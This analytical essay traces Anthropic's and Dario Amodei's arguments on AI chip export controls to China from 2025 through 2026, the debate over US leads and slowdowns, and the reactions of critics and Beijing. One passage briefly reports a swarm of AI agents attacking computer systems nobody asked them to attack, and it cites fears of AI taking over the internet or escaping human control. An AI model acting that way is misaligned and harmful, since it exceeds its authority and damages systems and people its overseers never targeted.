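Anthropic had more success with the H20, at least for a while. On April 9 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that officials were worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Anthropic's reason was different, but the rule also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory delivers data. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it no longer needed.

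H20 sales were far larger than any smuggling case Anthropic had listed. According to press reports Anthropic cited, China received about 1 million H20s in 2024, and Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million more for $16 billion before the restriction. The Singapore case was worth about 2 percent as much as those orders. Amodei had written that only export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips, but the controls at the time allowed Nvidia to sell China millions of H20s.

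The administration reversed itself in July 2025 and began reviewing license applications late that month. Some Chinese customers got approval in August. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue, but Fortune (2025) reported that they had published no regulation to that effect. Nvidia's finance chief said in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had not shipped any H20s under the new licenses by August 27.

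Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had been arguing for months in favor of chip sales to China. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that demand would continue without American companies, and that Huawei was already stepping in and building data centers in other countries. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, they keep writing software for them, which makes it harder for Huawei to win customers anywhere. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, likewise argued that H20 sales would deny Huawei a protected home market from which to expand abroad. Huang also says that revenue from China helps fund research in the United States.

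The argument about research money is the weaker of the two. H20 sales brought Nvidia $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. But Nvidia (2025) also reported that its total revenue had grown 69 percent in a year, so it was not short of money for research.

Anthropic answered the argument about dependence in July, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The company welcomed most of the plan, including faster permits for data centers and more government testing of models. The plan called denying adversaries advanced AI compute a matter of national security, and Anthropic used that wording to argue against the H20 decision. It pointed out that Huawei's chips beat the H20 in raw computing power but that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, so selling it would give China something it could not make. Anthropic also said that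 sales would not "divert the Chinese Communist Party from its quest for self-reliance."

This is a good answer to the hope that Beijing will settle for dependence, since China planned to build its own chip industry years before the controls. It doesn't fully answer Huang, who is talking about Huawei's customers and software rather than the party's intentions. Anthropic had written in April that Chinese chip software lagged far behind and could take years of investment to catch up. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to make that investment, and DeepSeek has since done some of this work for Huawei.

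The dispute depends largely on whether US chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, each H20 adds to China's total and takes little business from Huawei, which supports Anthropic's position. That was roughly the situation in 2025, when even US officials who disagreed about policy described Huawei's output as small. Huang's argument would be stronger if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell.

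### Does Anthropic's position serve its own business?

Nvidia's statement in May also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Anthropic could benefit commercially from export controls. It competes with DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, whose cheap models put pressure on its prices, and fewer chips in China would hold those companies back. Anthropic also competes for chips, and a ban on sales to China could leave more for it. It wrote in April that supply was limiting the compute available to US developers. Other parts of the March submission were plainly good for Anthropic's business, such as the proposal to add AI to every federal workflow that involves text, images, audio or video.

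Amodei had already called for blocking adversaries' access to chips in October 2024, before the V3 and R1 models made DeepSeek a well-known rival. The position put Anthropic in conflict with Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, and with the Trump administration. In September 2025 Anthropic, which had already barred users in China, also barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. In a statement the next month, Amodei said this meant "forgoing significant short-term revenue," though the statement gave no figure. He also said the real risk to American leadership was filling China's data centers with US chips.

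The customer limits are decent evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, though they also benefit the company. They make distillation harder, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using it to copy American models. Anthropic also asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would keep rivals from picking up the customers it had turned away.

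Nvidia also had billions of dollars at stake, and a company can be right about a policy that benefits it. The conflict of interest matters most for claims that outsiders can't check. For example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Congress in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) that Anthropic's tests showed DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the US lead from 18 months to 6. R1 looks more alarming by that figure than it did in Amodei's account in January, when he found it much less interesting than V3. Clark used his answers to argue against H20 sales.

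The limits also fit poorly with Amodei's suggestion to ChinaTalk seven months earlier that a US company could sell China access to powerful AI for peaceful uses, since they further restricted that access. Anthropic justified the limits by saying that Chinese law can force firms to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, and that American AI should not help Chinese platforms win customers abroad.

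### From the H20 to the H200

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made the company's case to a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He noted that China had plenty of talent and was ahead in electricity, having added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. By his account, China meaningfully lagged only in compute.

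Some supporters of chip sales had talked of getting China "addicted" to American technology. Chhabra replied that Beijing would accept only other countries' addiction to China. He said China would buy what it needed until it could make everything itself, as he thought it had done in 5G telecommunications equipment. He considered chipmaking equipment the most durable source of leverage, because buyers can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, while a full set of machines is exceptionally hard to copy. He also wanted to close off remote access to chips and models.

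Chhabra overstated the production gap when he told the senators that US companies probably make about 100 times as many AI chips as China, citing June testimony by Commerce Department officials. Epoch AI's later estimates for Nvidia and Huawei put the 2025 ratio below six to one, though the gap in total computing power is wider.

Amodei praised the administration for refusing to sell China Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Blackwell, and urged it to withhold the H200 as well. The H200 is a more serious matter than the H20 because it doesn't have the H20's weakness in training. It has the same computing power as the H100 and faster memory.

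Six weeks later the government eased its limits on H200 sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption that licenses for the H200 and similar chips would be refused with case-by-case review. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, said that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem," according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

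The conditions address some of Anthropic's concerns. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity needed for them. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. But the limit on quantity is loose. Shipments of a chip to China may reach 50 percent of the number shipped to US customers, so if those customers had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000. Anthropic's April proposals would have required a country at high risk of smuggling to have a government agreement to host a tenth of that number.

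The agency kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China, an area where the op-ed had called for tighter rules. A Chinese company might therefore get a license to install H200s in Shanghai but would normally be refused one to install them in Malaysia.

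## The 2026 essays and the change in what the lead is for

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, five days after the eased rule on H200 sales took effect, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China to arming North Korea. He put the comparison in writing on January 26 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of powerful AI. There, the United States sells North Korea nuclear weapons and then brags that it is "winning" because Boeing made the missile casings. He was mocking the idea that America wins by spreading its technology around the world.

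The analogy goes too far, since nuclear weapons have no peaceful use and most of what people do with chips is harmless. But much of the essay is about how dangerous powerful AI could make a dictatorship, and if Amodei is right about that, revenue and market share are poor reasons to sell the chips.

### Permanent autocracy

In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei had worried mainly about Chinese military dominance. He now added that AI could make autocracy permanent. Today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel those people will be. Dictators with AI might not need those people. Amodei describes drone swarms that follow every citizen, surveillance systems that list everyone who disagrees with the government, and personal AI agents that shape their users' opinions over years. A government could also use AI as a "virtual Bismarck" to advise it on strategy.

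In his view, other countries could defend themselves only with AI about as powerful as the attacker's. He doesn't trust nuclear deterrence to protect them, because powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. So he thinks safety depends on who has the best AI. Here he also explains why a lead compounds, which the op-ed had only asserted. Each generation of AI helps build the next, so the leader may pull away until nobody can catch up. He wants to keep an authoritarian country from reaching that point first.

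A stable balance of power among blocs with powerful AI would still worry Amodei, because each government could repress its own people even if no bloc could defeat the others.

Chip controls can't do much about that last danger. Amodei says in a footnote that the controls can slow autocracies for a few years at most, because after that "they will build their own chips." Beijing could then use AI against its own population even if the US was still ahead. He hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain such governments, and he wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, but he doesn't explain how either would restrain Beijing at home.

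### A buffer to spend

In January Amodei still called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable," because authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. But he saw a path to a slight slowdown. If democracies denied China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, they would gain a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably.

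He had suggested something similar on ChinaTalk in 2025, but his main written arguments were about gaining a lasting advantage. In the January essay, he also treats the lead as something to use up.

The buffer is temporary, since China is developing its own chips whether or not anyone uses the time for safety work. Amodei adds in another footnote that he would oppose chip sales even if powerful AI were much further off, repeating Anthropic's argument that China will build its own industry with or without them. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* has a different emphasis, describing the main task as not squandering America's advantage. A company or government that thinks this way will find it hard to decide that the time has come to use that advantage for safety.

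Amodei also argues that democracies with a lead should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI harder to judge, because democracies may need both. His main fear is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Among the actors he worries about, he ranks democratic governments second, after the Chinese Communist Party, and he also includes AI companies.

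### The entente returns, with more rules

Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from World War II. He argued that democracies should therefore share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They should also agree on compatible safety rules, spread the economic benefits of AI, defend each other, and cooperate on job losses.

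Much of this comes from the 2024 entente proposal, including the shared benefits that the op-ed had dropped and the plan to make membership steadily more attractive. The new coalition would start with democracies, then admit less natural partners that met its standards, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join."

That makes it possible again for China to join, at least in principle. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and Amodei had written in January that China's government already practiced it against the Uyghurs. Beijing would have to change how it governs before it could join, so the offer is unlikely to affect its decisions in the few years that the controls might provide.

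Amodei also backed two bills in Congress. MATCH is meant to align allies' limits on chipmaking equipment with America's, and OVERWATCH would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China.

On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic itself, ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The department cited national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic had to withdraw the models and could not restore them until July 1, Lawfare reported in October.

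Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but his June essay also called for outside testing, four specific grounds for a ban, and protection against arbitrary decisions. Export law let officials block models faster, without any of those safeguards. In January he had praised chip controls as simple rules that mostly just work, and the June order showed how easily a government can use the same powers for other purposes.

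### Kimi K3 and open models

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, and then let anyone download its weights. Some people in the American industry blamed Anthropic for pushing the Trump administration toward a harder line on open models. Amodei replied that he did not want to ban open-weight models but objected to selling chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

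The two positions are compatible. Chip limits make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model or run many copies of Kimi K3, whereas an American ban on open weights would not stop a Chinese company from publishing them. But chip limits do nothing about a model that is already out. Anyone with enough American chips can run Kimi K3, including governments that Amodei wants in his coalition.

### Slower at home, tighter abroad

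In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

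His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same kind of access as an employee, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

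Amodei also asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He had been less worried about rented chips in early 2025.

In the French journal Le Grand Continent, Puel (2026), *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, saw a reversal, pointing out that in January Amodei had considered slowing down essentially impossible. That is true of a large slowdown, but the September plan builds on the January buffer. Under the plan, democracies may slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, and the controls protect that lead.

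### How much slowing can the lead pay for?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it well. The measured US lead in late 2026 was only about two to seven months, depending on the method, which is too short to provide the extra time he wants.

If the US were seven months ahead and halved its rate of progress, the effect on its lead would depend on what China did.

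| China's speed | When China catches up | Extra time the US has gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | After 14 months | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | After 28 months | 14 months |
| Half | Never | No limit |

If China keeps its speed, the extra time the US gains by slowing down can't exceed its original lead, however gently it slows. If the US uses all of that time, China will catch up, and the US won't have the comfortable win that Amodei described in January. To get a year or more, the US needs a longer lead or slower Chinese progress.

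This is why the two halves of his plan belong together. It also suggests an answer to critics such as Leavy (*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, 2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. On the AI risk forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, 2026) likewise separate what China develops itself from what it gets through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

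How much China would slow is a guess, though. If its companies depend heavily on American models, the second row of the table is plausible. If they are close behind mainly because of their own engineers, the first row is more likely and Leavy has a point.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because he measures the lead in computing power, and he estimates that the US has about nine times as much as China. Like RAND, he values computing power for the AI workers it can run across the economy. He adds that as AI takes over more of the research, extra chips can run more AI researchers. On this view, the US could give up a few months of its lead in model quality and still be much stronger.

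That may well become true, but so far the advantage in chips has not produced a growing lead in models. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power while US companies kept theirs separate, or if the export controls failed. The second matters more here, because a US that had slowed down would rely on the controls even more than it does now.

### Who checks?

The size of the US lead is supposed to determine how far the US may slow down, but Amodei doesn't say who would decide how large the lead is. The evaluators in his first step can check whether an American company is keeping its promises, but they have no access to Moonshot or DeepSeek. Public test scores are a poor substitute because they leave out unreleased models. A company that doesn't want to slow down also has a strong incentive to report that China is close behind.

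An agreement with China would make the exact lead less important, but it would need its own verification. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing US–China talks on AI to prepare for that. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supported coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls." He welcomed the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. He also proposed legal speed limits in the US to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, but still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

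### Would a bigger lead make conflict more likely?

Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for what happens when one country arms to protect itself and its rival, seeing preparations for an attack, arms too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, applies the idea to Amodei's plan, writing that an overwhelming US lead could look to China like "a closing window." He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

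Amodei's words make this worry more serious. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside," and he raised the possibility that autocracy would no longer be an acceptable form of government. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the lead is meant for more than defense. The chip controls may also add to the danger around Taiwan, because a country that can't buy the best chips made there has less to lose if a war shuts the factories.

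Amodei could reply that giving up the lead wouldn't remove the dilemma. The US would fear a Chinese lead just as much, and he had argued in 2025 that an even race is the most dangerous kind. This is a fair defense of some lead, but it doesn't show that a bigger lead is always safer.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to get one that binds both sides. That only works if the US is willing to ease the pressure in return, but Amodei has so far treated the chip controls as something to keep whatever China agrees to.

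### Is a Chinese lead as dangerous as he says?

In the September essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger because China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard considers this "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Drones also require factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers, so having a better model wouldn't automatically give China a stronger military.

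Amodei argues more fully in the January essay than in the passage Bauschard attacks, but he doesn't answer Bauschard's question about the size of the lead. His image of Marines and swordsmen assumed a three-year gap, and it doesn't show that a three-month gap would matter much. Amodei's best reply is that a small lead could grow quickly once AI builds AI. By September he believed that AI had begun to build AI, but Chinese models were still only months behind, so the process had not produced a runaway leader.

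Bauschard also says that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey Beijing. This is slightly unfair, because Amodei does say that Chinese projects would risk losing control. He adds that US companies are "carefully preventing" that risk, which is hard to reconcile with the accidents that prompted his essay, one at OpenAI and similar, less severe ones at Anthropic and elsewhere.

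### Beijing's response

China answered within two days. Its foreign ministry called Amodei's warning "fearmongering," according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony." The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and, in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), repeated the charge that Anthropic wanted to hold back its competitors.

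Some American critics agreed about the tone. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War.

Most of the Chinese reaction was predictable, but Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by the Global Times, identified a real difficulty. Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, but he asks for measures meant to slow China down in the meantime. Governments do sometimes negotiate with rivals while restricting trade with them, and the United States and China agreed on the hotline later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit. But a hotline requires very little of China, so the visit gives little indication of whether Beijing would make the much larger concession of limiting its best models while the chip controls remain.

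### Policy in December 2026

The US government has since restricted remote access to advanced AI chips. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for these chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such data centers entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Unlike earlier complaints from Chinese companies, this one includes an estimate of the delay. If halving the rate of releases also halved progress, and other Chinese companies were in the same position, the US could slow to half speed without losing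 its lead. That is a lot to infer from an anonymously sourced forecast about one company, and the government can still grant licenses.

Limits on direct chip sales to China remain looser than Amodei wants, because the government still considers H200 sales case by case. On December 3, Congress was weighing stricter chip controls as part of the annual defense bill, and lawmakers wanted Trump's approval before moving ahead, according to The Washington Sun.
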